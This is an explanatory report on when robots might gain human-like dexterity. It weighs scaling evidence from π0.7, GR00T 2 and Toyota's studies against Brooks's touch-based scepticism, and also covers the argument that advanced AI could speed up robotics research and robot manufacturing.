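$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) \; \pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

Given a request ("clean the kitchen"), the model first writes the next step ("pick up the plate"), then produces the movements for that step. The request affects the movements only through the step, so the model can learn these two tasks from different data. Web pages and spoken advice help it choose a sensible step, and recordings from other robots help it carry the step out.

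The last stage is learning by trial and error. Physical Intelligence had earlier used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success, to let copies of a previous model practise single tasks such as making espresso. Ai and colleagues added recordings of that practice, including failures, to π0.7's training data. They labelled the recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions specify the top score, no mistakes and a brisk pace.

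With these labels, the single general model matched the specialists on espresso, box building and laundry, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. It did worse when the researchers removed either the practice recordings or the labels. When the team trained on larger but sloppier sets of laundry recordings, the model with labels kept improving, while the one without them could get worse. This is only indirect evidence that transfer grows with data, because laundry was in the training set. But the labels do remove one obstacle to adding data, since developers no longer have to throw away mediocre recordings.

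### Predicting the picture before the movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images directly into movements. Some developers instead train a *world action model*, which predicts how the scene will change and derives the movement from that prediction. A robot about to push a plug into a socket would predict both the path of its arm and what the camera will show once the plug touches the socket.

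The main attraction of training a robot's model to predict pictures is that it can learn from videos of people. A video of someone making a sandwich shows the model how bread, knives and hands move. The video contains no motor commands, so the model still needs some robot data to connect the pictures to commands for the robot's joints.

Nvidia introduced its version, GR00T 2, on 9 November 2026 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports the company's results. Average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia added more human video. On 50 tasks new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without help and 95% of the time after five demonstrations per task. In one chemistry task, which a robot learned only from human demonstrations, it lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted the paper with 65% success.

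The rise from 50% to 70% is some of the most direct support for the claim that more data improves performance. The jump from 40% to 95% is good evidence that pretraining makes new tasks easy to learn. But the five demonstrations totalled less than three minutes, or about half a minute each, so the tasks must have been short. Nvidia also ran the tests itself. Outside researchers should soon be able to check the results, since Nvidia plans to release the model's weights in December. It had not announced a licence when Maldonado (2026) wrote about the plan in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*.

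Dyna Robotics (2026) says its world action model, DYNA-2, demonstrates the "first true scaling law in robotics". The claim comes from a press release by a company that sells robots, and a scaling law found in one company's tests may not hold for other robots and tasks.

The two designs are already merging. In π0.7, a separate image model can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds ahead, and the main model uses the picture as part of its instructions. This helped most when the task went against the pattern in the training data. The robot had often moved food from a fridge to a microwave but never from a microwave to a fridge, and it needed the pictures to do the second task. A forecaster who is sceptical of one design therefore has little reason to give a much later date, because developers can borrow whatever works from the other.

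### Cleaning homes that the model had never seen

π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025, was the first of its models to clean kitchens and bedrooms in entirely new homes. The robots most like the ones in the test supplied about 400 hours of recordings from about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other robots, laboratory tasks and web images with captions.

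Black and colleagues tested the model in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, typically over two to five minutes. It earned partial credit for unfinished tasks, such as about 50% for putting half the dishes in the sink, so the scoring was more lenient than a homeowner who wanted an empty counter would be.

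The team then varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 and tested the resulting models in mock homes. Performance generally rose with more locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes, which suggests that for these tasks it could work almost as well in unfamiliar rooms as in familiar ones.

Every model in that comparison saw the same number of distinct examples, so the improvement came from variety, not volume. Similarly, in a later test on π0.7, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. More hours of data from the same hundred kitchens might therefore add little.

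A model trained only on recordings from the 104 locations, without the other data, did much worse. So did one trained only on data from the test homes, even though that data covered the rooms where it would work. This is strong evidence that broad pretraining lets skills transfer between homes. It doesn't show whether they transfer to new kinds of task, because the test chores were similar to ones in the training data.

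### General models against specialists

A company that tests its own model can easily bias the results in its favor, often without meaning to. The Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to avoid this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It compared models pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with models that had each learned a single task from scratch. It ran 1,800 real trials and, according to Epoch AI, 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, the order was random and the person running the robot did not know which model was controlling it.

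The pretrained models did better overall once the researchers tuned them on the specific task. In simulation, they needed less than 30% of the task data to match a specialist. In setting a real breakfast table, a tuned model with 15% of the data beat a specialist with all of it. The advantage grew when the researchers changed the conditions, for example by introducing unfamiliar objects.

Without that tuning, the pretrained model did no better than the specialists on the real-world tasks, and sometimes did worse, even on tasks in its training data. The team later found an error in how it prepared the data, which may partly explain these results. Even with tuning, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials of one simulated task, turning a cup upside down.

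Toyota's results support the premise that pretraining transfers to new tasks, in the modest sense that new tasks then take less data to teach. In simulation, the researchers also found that performance on new tasks rose as they pretrained on more of their data. But the advantage of a large pretraining set shrank when the task itself had plenty of data. A factory that repeats one movement for years can collect plenty of data on it, so it has less to gain from a general model than a household does.

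Neither Toyota nor Physical Intelligence tested whether larger models transfer better. Toyota kept the same design throughout, and the π0.5 and π0.7 experiments varied the data and the instructions. RT-2 was far larger than its 35-million-parameter predecessor, but it also brought knowledge from the web, so the improvement could have come from either. The half of the premise about model size therefore rests mostly on analogy with text. Larger models also take longer to respond, which matters more for a robot than for a chatbot because a robot has to react in time. π0.7 has 5 billion parameters, making it about 35 times smaller than GPT-3.

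### Combining skills in new ways

Language models can combine skills they learned separately, such as translating a sentence and giving the result in a particular computer format. If robots could do this with movements, developers would not need to record every task. Ai and colleagues report signs of this ability in π0.7.

In the clearest case, the team collected shirt-folding data on small, light robot arms, then had the model fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never folded laundry in training. The model succeeded 80% of the time. It also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from straight above, whereas the people who steered the small arms often tilted the gripper.

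For comparison, ten experienced operators steered the industrial arms through the same task for the first time and succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model therefore handled the change of machine about as well as skilled operators did. This doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person, because the operators were using unfamiliar and rather clumsy arms and would surely have done better with their hands.

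A more ambitious task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, was less successful. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then trained the planning part of the model on those spoken instructions, after which the robot could do the task alone. Nobody had to steer the robot at any point, so teaching it this way could be much cheaper than recording demonstrations.

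The company searched its training data for where the model had learned about air fryers, and found two episodes in which a robot closed one and some related recordings in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they often can't tell whether a task is really new. They argue that this hardly matters, because combining skills means recombining familiar pieces. That describes the ability fairly, but whether a task is new still matters for forecasts. If the robot needs to have seen most of the pieces, its progress on new work will depend on how many kinds of work the data already covers.

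### Useful work before the money runs out

The premise that investors will keep funding robots has the least evidence. Investment in humanoid robots roughly doubled in 2025, but that doesn't show how long investors will stay patient.

Robot models have some early customers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck on a commercial job with nobody in the cab. Another company's robot smooths the edges of parts used to build that same robot, after four days of work with the model. The announcement gives no failure rates or costs. Customers still upload their own recordings and tune the model to their job, which is closer to how people used language models in 2019 than to how they use ChatGPT.

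Other companies pay for much of the pretraining that robot models depend on. The robot model π0.7 began as Gemma 3, a vision-language model that Google had already trained. Each time AI companies improve such models for office work, robot developers get a better starting point. Progress could therefore continue even if many robotics startups fail.

General models are starting to control robots. According to 易, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another benchmark, RoboLab-120. If this continues, robots would follow the path of language models almost literally. The obstacle is speed, since GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds for each decision, while a fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds. A robot can wait 18 seconds between decisions when stacking boxes, but not when handling anything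 that can slip.

### Striking successes and frequent failures

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still doubt that useful household robots are close. A model that has learned thousands of tasks will sometimes do something remarkable, and its developers will film it, but the film doesn't show that the robot is reliable.

The developers' own figures support this objection. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks π0.7 has seen, but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. GR00T 2 fails six times in ten on new tasks without demonstrations. Failures are also hard to predict. According to BusinessGhana, Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, told a reporter that it is very hard to trace where the model's knowledge comes from or where it will succeed or fail. If a robot always fails at glassware, its owner can wash the glasses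 by hand, but someone has to watch a robot that fails unpredictably.

Supporters can reply that GPT-3 was unreliable too, and that people who judged language models by their failures in 2020 badly underestimated them. They can also point to GR00T 2's jump to 95% after five demonstrations, since a robot's initial failures matter less if a few minutes of teaching fixes most of them.

The disagreement is therefore about how quickly robots' failure rate on new tasks will fall, and the published results provide little evidence about that. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 follows instructions in unfamiliar rooms much better than its earlier models, but the company chose the tests and cannot be sure which tasks are new to the model. A better test would have outsiders choose a few hundred household and workshop tasks, keep them secret, and run each new model on the same list without extra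 training. Many sceptics would have to move their forecasts earlier if the failure rate halved with every generation, but the comparison with language models would look much weaker if the rate stayed near 30% while demonstrations grew more impressive.

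## The view that dexterity will take decades

People who expect dexterity to take decades usually start from the lack of data on force. A language model learns from text and produces text, but a robot hand has to produce forces, which most recordings of people using their hands don't include. These forecasters accept that pretraining worked for language, but think robots still lack the sensors and recordings that would make it work for hands.

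### Moravec's paradox

This view draws on an observation known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Natural selection has refined sight and movement for so long that people find them effortless, although the brain does a huge amount of work. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, and people are not very good at it, so a machine has less to match.

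Robots still struggle with many physical tasks that children find easy. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) points out that four-year-olds can open doors with handles they have never seen before and close them safely behind them. A nine-year-old could carry a light parcel from a van, up unfamiliar steps and into a dark porch. He knows of no laboratory robot that can do anything close to this.

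The paradox is weaker as an explanation. If evolutionary age determined how hard a skill is for machines, they should have learned the oldest skills last. But vision is older than language, and neural networks became the leading method for labelling images in 2012, about ten years before chatbots became fluent. Running is also very old, and a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a 2026 competition in Beijing, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) describes the race and adds that no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

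Robots learned to run because developers could train balance and gait by trial and error in simulation, and because newer motors have enough give for a real robot to withstand its mistakes. Running is also easier to learn because a track is predictable, while a shirt changes shape whenever someone touches it. Moravec's paradox therefore describes a pattern, but forecasters can't use it to predict when that pattern will end. To do that, they need to know what makes handling objects harder to learn than running.

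### What a fingertip senses

Rodney Brooks thinks dexterity depends on touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match lying on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one, even though she can still feel the rest of her hand.

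The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation, which helps a person feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before the object visibly moves. Deeper in the skin, Pacinian corpuscles detect vibrations from further away, and Ruffini endings detect stretching. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure length and tension.

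Most robot hands are much simpler. The most common design is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, which dates from the mid-1960s, although newer versions may have a camera in the hand. In many recent robots, the current in a motor is proportional to its force, so the motor also works as a rough force sensor. It can measure how hard a finger is pushing, but not exactly where the finger is touching the object or whether the object is slipping. Brooks therefore thinks some sensors have to be in the robot's skin.

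The hand also has to last. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. He gives no lifetimes for them, but the rest of a robot can last for years. One Sawyer robot, made by his former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous operation, when it stopped work in late 2025. A hand that closed once every ten seconds would have to close 12.7 million times to last as long, and any touch-sensitive skin would have to survive the same wear.

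The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had spent her life learning to use her fingertips and then lost the feeling in them, whereas a robot could learn from the start with other senses. Readers of the essay made this point, and one mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from other people's and falls short of what factory work or nursing requires. He added that no camera on a robot's head would solve the problem of reaching into a bag's inside pocket, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one.

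### Forces that a camera doesn't record

Simple mechanics shows what is missing from a video of someone picking up a glass. Suppose two fingers hold an object of mass $m$ by its sides. Friction has to support the weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. For a 300-gram glass, this gives about 2.9 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.5 and 7.4 newtons if the glass is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2. The wet glass needs two and a half times the force, but the fingers are in almost the same place in both videos.

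Roboticists have known how to control force for more than 40 years. They program an arm to behave as if a spring connected it to its target:

$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

Here $x$ is the arm's actual position and $k$ is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, gives the example of a robot writing on a whiteboard. The spring should be soft toward the board, so the robot doesn't crush the pen, and stiff along the surface, so the letters come out right.

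Stiffness matters because robots misjudge positions. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks's, guesses from videos that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to between 1 and 3 cm. A 1 cm error produces 100 newtons of force with a stiff spring of 10,000 newtons per metre, roughly the weight of a 10 kg sack, and 2 newtons with a soft spring of 200 newtons per metre. But traditional force control requires engineers to know a lot about the task in advance, and most of today's learned models control position instead.

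Robots can partly compensate by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which is possible if the driver creeps forward. Moving slowly to compensate helps explain why the humanoid Atlas is slow when it grasps car parts but moves gracefully when it touches only the floor.

The spring equation also shows a gap in Brooks's argument. When a person steers a robot, the recording can include the positions they commanded. If they command the gripper to close further than the glass allows, the fingers stop at the glass, and they press harder the further the commanded position is past it. A model that copies those commands therefore also reproduces some of the force. A video of a person's bare hands contains no commands, so the argument is strongest against plans to learn mainly from such videos, such as the plans Figure and Tesla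 announced in 2025. It is weaker against models trained on teleoperation, though the operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching and have to judge the force by eye.

### Recordings of touch

Brooks also responds to the argument that learning from huge amounts of data has beaten every other approach. He thinks it worked for speech, pictures and text because engineers already knew how to prepare the data. Speech software cuts sound into frames of around 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. The image networks that succeeded in the 2010s had a structure inspired by the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models divide text into word pieces from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and GPT-3 represents each piece as 12,288 numbers.

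People have long recorded sounds, pictures and words for others to hear, see and read later, but they have no comparable way to record a touch and play it back to someone else. It is therefore unclear which features of touch a robot should learn from, and there is no archive to train it on. Brooks objects to what the recordings contain, while Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, has estimated how much more data robots need.

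The part about preparing data is less convincing. Newer image networks have dropped much of the built-in visual structure and do at least as well when trained on enough pictures. But they still need the data, so the lack of touch recordings remains a problem.

Language models also pose a problem for Brooks's argument. Many researchers expected that a machine would need experience of the world to become fluent, and Brooks admits that the success of models trained only on text surprised him. A reader asked whether video might turn out to be enough for dexterity, as text was for fluency. Video might be enough for some tasks, since a squashed sponge or a bending twig gives a clue to the force on it, but a rigid glass gives almost no clue.

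Researchers are starting to record touch. Agrawal's group built a device that holds a robot hand about 10 cm from a person's. The person's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel some of the force on their joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data, but far from capturing everything a person feels. If companies collected such recordings on a large scale, one of his main reasons for expecting dexterity to take decades would weaken.

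Brooks also thinks developers are training robots to do the wrong thing. Most train a *policy*, a rule that turns the latest sensor readings into the next action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. Models that write down their next step before moving already do some of this, but they don't use touch. In his January scorecard, Brooks is confident that companies are collecting the wrong data and training for the wrong thing, at least for the next ten years. He also suspects, with less confidence, that learning may not be the right approach at all.

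### The objections of LeCun and Hurst

Yann LeCun doubts the method more than the data. According to *Media Monitor*, he said at Davos in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He has long argued that the physical world is harder to predict than text. A language model picks from a fixed list of word pieces and can give each one a probability, but there is no such list of the ways a towel can fall. He favours models that predict the important features of what will happen and ignore the rest.

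If LeCun is right, progress depends on finding a better method, which could take two years or twenty, so his argument doesn't imply a late date. Some developers are already moving toward his approach by training models to predict how a scene will change.

Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, says it is fundamentally flawed to think that more training data is the answer. He attributes the problem to the robot's body. In an interview with Flaig, in *‘It’s a major inflection point for humanity’*, he describes engineers who put motors on a robot's joints and assume that only the control software is left to solve. "And that's a trap," he says. A person's foot can land on ground that is slightly higher or lower than expected, and their arms swing freely. A typical robot arm is nearly rigid and lacks this flexibility, which more training data can't provide.

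Hurst told Quanta Magazine that with the right kind of motor, developers can let a neural network practise a million times in simulation and get good behaviour on the real robot. He sells robots designed around this idea, so he has a commercial reason to stress the importance of the body. He expects robots to take about ten years to do useful work in homes, which is longer than company leaders tend to predict but less than "decades".

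Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, thinks people who blame the hardware are making excuses, because today's robots are very capable when a person steers them. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot, the hardware is good enough, and the software is at fault when the robot fails on its own. But in Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, even experienced operators failed about one time in five, so the industrial arms or their controls were part of the problem.

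Although Carolina Parada leads robotics at Google DeepMind, which develops vision-language-action models, she shares some of the skeptics' doubts. She said her team had been surprised by how far robots could get without other sensing, but she thought that even an internet-sized collection of position data would very likely not be enough on its own. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, goes much further and says the design is "doomed to fail".

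### Brooks's predictions and his record

Since 2018, Brooks has published predictions with dates attached, and he scores them himself. The table lists his main predictions about robots and, for comparison, two about AI in general.

| Prediction | Date he gave | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot takes a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory no earlier than 2025, deployed no earlier than 2028 | No demonstration |
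| A robot physically helps elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 "I hope!" | Open |
| Deployed robots' dexterity remains "pathetic" beside human hands | Beyond 2036 | Open |
| AI has a new "next big thing" after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right, in 2023 |
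| A conversational agent keeps long-term context | Laboratory no earlier than 2023, deployed in 2025 | Too optimistic, in his view |

Brooks judges that he was a little too optimistic overall. In July 2026, 18 months early, he scored his deployment dates for parcels and elderly care as correct because he saw no chance of either happening by 2028.

This record is less impressive than it sounds. Most of his predictions are of the form "no earlier than", so a technology that never arrives counts as a success. His predictions that something will happen by a certain date are a harder test, and some of those have been wrong. For example, he expected space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies involved has paused its flights and the other is still building new vehicles.

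He has also underestimated progress. He correctly predicted that something big would happen in AI, but did not foresee that it would be language models. He also did not foresee how quickly SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches would increase, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. Falcon 9 shows that complicated hardware does not always spread slowly.

The word "pathetic" will also be hard to score. Brooks says that deployed dexterity may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic. Holson has proposed a clearer test, a list of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do. One is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. Another is to clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand. A humanoid on sale in 2036 that could reliably do most of these tasks would be strong evidence against Brooks's view.

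In his 2025 essay, he predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His prediction of decades is about humanoids that can take over people's manual jobs and do them just as well. If a company made money from a clumsy humanoid in 2030, that would refute the more cautious ten-year prediction but not the bolder one about decades.

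Brooks also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. Today's robots keep their balance by putting a lot of energy into their legs, which can hit someone hard if the robot falls. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by eight and, by his estimate, the energy by at least as much. He advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size humanoid.

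In September 2026 Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely near people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). This is the most direct challenge so far to any of his predictions about humanoids. But the design doesn't yet show that the robot is safe in practice, and he could still be right if it turns out to depend on a new mechanical system.

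### Working without a human hand

Some useful jobs need little or no sense of touch. Holson explains that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts by pinching and pulling, check its grip by sight, and be off by a centimetre or more without spoiling the fold. Laundry robots are therefore a poor test of Brooks's argument. Coring an apple is a better test because the tool has to push through the fruit, and a robot trained with the methods Tedrake works on has done it in a demonstration. Kuindersma agrees that not every useful task needs force control, but he thinks it is essential for a generally useful humanoid.

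Sensing force is also getting cheaper, because motors that double as force sensors have fallen in price over the past decade and save the cost of separate sensors. These motors help a robot push a door or hold a tool, but they don't give it anything like the skin of a fingertip.

A robot can also avoid the problem by using suction cups instead of fingers. The cups bend to fit whatever they touch and the vacuum grips it, so the robot mainly has to choose where to place them. Brooks says suction cups have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles since 2018, while jointed hands have improved very slowly. Some companies now choose plastic packaging bags that suction won't tear. He accepts that cameras alone may be enough to train this kind of gripper.

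Other researchers doubt that a robot should look like a person. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said that humanoids are rarely the right solution today. A robot on wheels is more stable and easier to control for a task like moving a block. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested that many specialised robots working together might match a person's range of abilities.

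Brooks agrees with much of this. He expects plenty of "humanoids" by about 2040, many of them with wheels and simple grippers. Specialised machines could therefore take over a large amount of physical work even if he is right that dexterity will take decades. His argument matters much less for forecasting when robots will do most warehouse work than for forecasting when a single robot will be able to do any job in a house.

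### Results from 2026

Some evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics. In March, Hurst and Kuindersma both said that the humanoids they had worked on could not yet reliably manage any staircase or doorway. Agility's deployed robots still do simple jobs such as moving bins, and the Neo home robot needs a remote operator for most tasks. The year's more impressive videos are weaker evidence because, as Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

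On the other side, π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar arms about as well as skilled operators did, which suggests that software is catching up with people operating the same machine. But folding is among the tasks that depend least on touch. Nvidia's filter-paper test is more relevant to Brooks's argument because paper crumples easily and weakens when wet. GR00T 2's 65% success rate on that test is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots can't learn delicate handling by copying people.

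## The view that advanced AI will speed up robotics

Sceptics about robot dexterity estimate how long the remaining problems will take partly from how long people have already worked on them. Other forecasters think this history will soon stop being a good guide, because advanced AI will do much of the research and speed up progress. *Advanced AI* here means systems that match or beat people at the mental work of scientists, engineers and managers.

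People who hold this view argue that AI could shorten the research that leads to capable robots, and then help factories make those robots faster. A forecaster can accept the first claim and doubt the second. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, written at the research organisation Forethought, is mostly about the second. It argues that robots and factories could produce more robots and factories, with each round quicker than the last.

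### From AI managers to robots that build robots

AI can start to speed up robotics before robots work well, by directing human workers. An AI system could guide a person through building a gearbox, watching through a head-mounted camera and giving instructions through an earpiece. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction would make individual workers about twice as productive, and that better management of whole firms would raise productivity by a further factor of three.

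These numbers come from differences among today's workers and firms. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times the average. That implies 1.6 times for someone three standard deviations above, and a second study implies 1.9. For firms, two standard deviations correspond to 1.7 to 3.7 times. The estimate therefore assumes that AI could make an ordinary worker about as productive as the very best. That is optimistic, because some of the best workers are stronger or more practised, advantages that an earpiece can't supply.

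Next, as robots become cheaper and able to do more of the jobs, they replace the human workers. At first there are too few robots to speed up industry as a whole. That changes once robots can do all the physical work of making robots, including mining the ore and building the machine tools, because every new robot then adds to the workforce that makes the next one. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also describe a last stage in which factories build with atomic precision. This stage is the most speculative, and forecasts of when robots will do ordinary manual work don't depend on it.

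### How quickly robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the starting speed in two ways, both of which assume today's machinery and plentiful AI to run it. One treats industry as a machine for making more of itself. If factories and equipment worth $K$ add value of $V$ a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories and equipment, the stock doubles in roughly

$$T = \frac{K}{V}$$

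For US manufacturing in 2022, the ratio of capital to annual output was 5.4 to 2.6, so the sector would need about two years to produce as much capital as it already had. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. But the ratio leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on, and part of each year's output would have to replace worn-out machines.

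The other method estimates how long a humanoid would take to earn back its cost. A hypothetical robot that cost $50,000 and did $10,000 worth of work a month would take five months, which is also the basic result in *The Industrial Explosion*. Some corrections raise that estimate and others lower it, and together they bring it to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, and their overall estimate is less precise than either method's, at a few years rather than months or decades. For comparison, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026), the number of industrial robots in use grew 9% in 2025, to 5 million. At that rate the number doubles in eight years.

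The doubling time would then shrink, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Going from 100,000 robots to 1 billion takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at one doubling a year. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the same growth takes less than six years.

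They also suggest, based on animals, that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complex things can copy themselves that fast. But this is little evidence of when engineers could build a machine that does it. Energy also limits the number of robots. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots as efficient as human bodies, it could run about 100 trillion of them, or more than 12,000 per person. Forecasts for the next few decades are far below that limit.

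### An AI date plus a lag

On this view, the date of capable robots, $R$, depends on the date of advanced AI, $A$, and the lag between them, $L$:

$$R = A + L$$

Suppose forecaster A expects advanced AI in 2030, forecaster B expects it in 2040, and both think capable robots will follow five years later. A then expects capable robots in 2035, and B expects them in 2045. They differ by ten years even though they agree about robotics, so experiments on robot hands would not narrow the gap.

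Each forecaster is also less certain about the robot date than about the date for advanced AI. If A's date for advanced AI has a standard deviation of 4 years, the lag has a standard deviation of 3 years, and the two are independent, then the robot date has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ years. The true figure may be smaller, because if advanced AI arrived later, human researchers would have more time to make progress before then, which would shorten the lag.

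Human researchers might also get there without advanced AI. If $H$ is the date by which they would, the formula becomes

$$R = \min(H,\; A + L)$$

If both forecasters think people would manage it by 2042, B's date moves from 2045 to 2042 and the gap falls to seven years.

This view makes robot forecasts vary more than they would among people who agree on $H$ and ignore advanced AI. But it doesn't by itself make experts disagree more about robots than about AI. Counting from the end of 2026, A and B expect to wait about 4 and 14 years for advanced AI, and about 9 and 19 years for robots. They differ by ten years on both, but the ratio between their waiting times is smaller for robots (2.1, compared with 3.5 for AI). Disagreement would be wider about robots only if people also disagreed about the lag between advanced AI and robots.

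*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI and robots could keep themselves running and growing with no human labour. This is a later milestone than robots that do most manual jobs. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not be reached within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, although he said the necessary mental abilities might well exist within ten. Their disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how long it would take to get from those abilities to self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks today's robots are held back mainly by their software, which advanced AI could improve quickly, while Lee puts more weight on their bodies and the cost of repairing them.

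### AI systems as robotics researchers

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the best evidence that AI can do original research. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a Millennium-level result by the end of 2027. This was partly because he expected AI to be much better at solving hard problems with known answers than at producing new insights, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small.

A computer can check some robotics work, as it can in mathematics. An AI system can write a training program, run it in simulation and read the score, or calculate the forces on a new gear. But a robot finger design still has to work on real objects after it passes such checks, whereas a proof is finished once someone has checked it. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI will come up with good ideas for robots, but weak evidence about how many physical trials those ideas will need.

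In August 2025 Anthropic asked employees who weren't robotics experts to program a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the company's model Claude did the work. Claude Opus 4.7 finished four tasks in under 10 minutes, according to AI Beat's *project fetch phase two* (2026). The human team with help from an older Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without AI had taken 361. But the dog failed to fetch the ball, as Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) notes. Because the comparison is with beginners, it shows that AI can replace a lot of routine programming, but not that it can outdo roboticists.

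Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) went further in *ENPIRE* and let AI agents run the research. People first helped the agents build a way to reset the scene and judge success automatically. The agents then read the literature, rewrote the training code, tried it on two-armed robots and studied the failures. The agents reached 99% success at tasks such as putting pins into small holes and cutting a zip tie. That figure allows for eight retries, though, so a robot that succeeded on fewer than half of its attempts could reach it if the attempts were independent.

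In the experiment, all three AI systems learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real robots, where friction and hardware vary from one trial to the next. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, making the work only 2.5 times faster. With eight robots, the machines were idle for more of the time while agents read one another's results. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the limit is access to robots rather than computing power.

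Simulation can reduce the number of real trials. At Berkeley, researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In less than an hour, the model built a working simulation that included how the sponge deforms. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026) reports that the resulting program worked on a real robot, although in one test the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over. The team used the video of that failure to correct the simulation. Ambi Robotics has used the same approach to update about 30% of its US fleet of parcel sorters. In tests, the gain was more than 15,000 parcels per robot per year.

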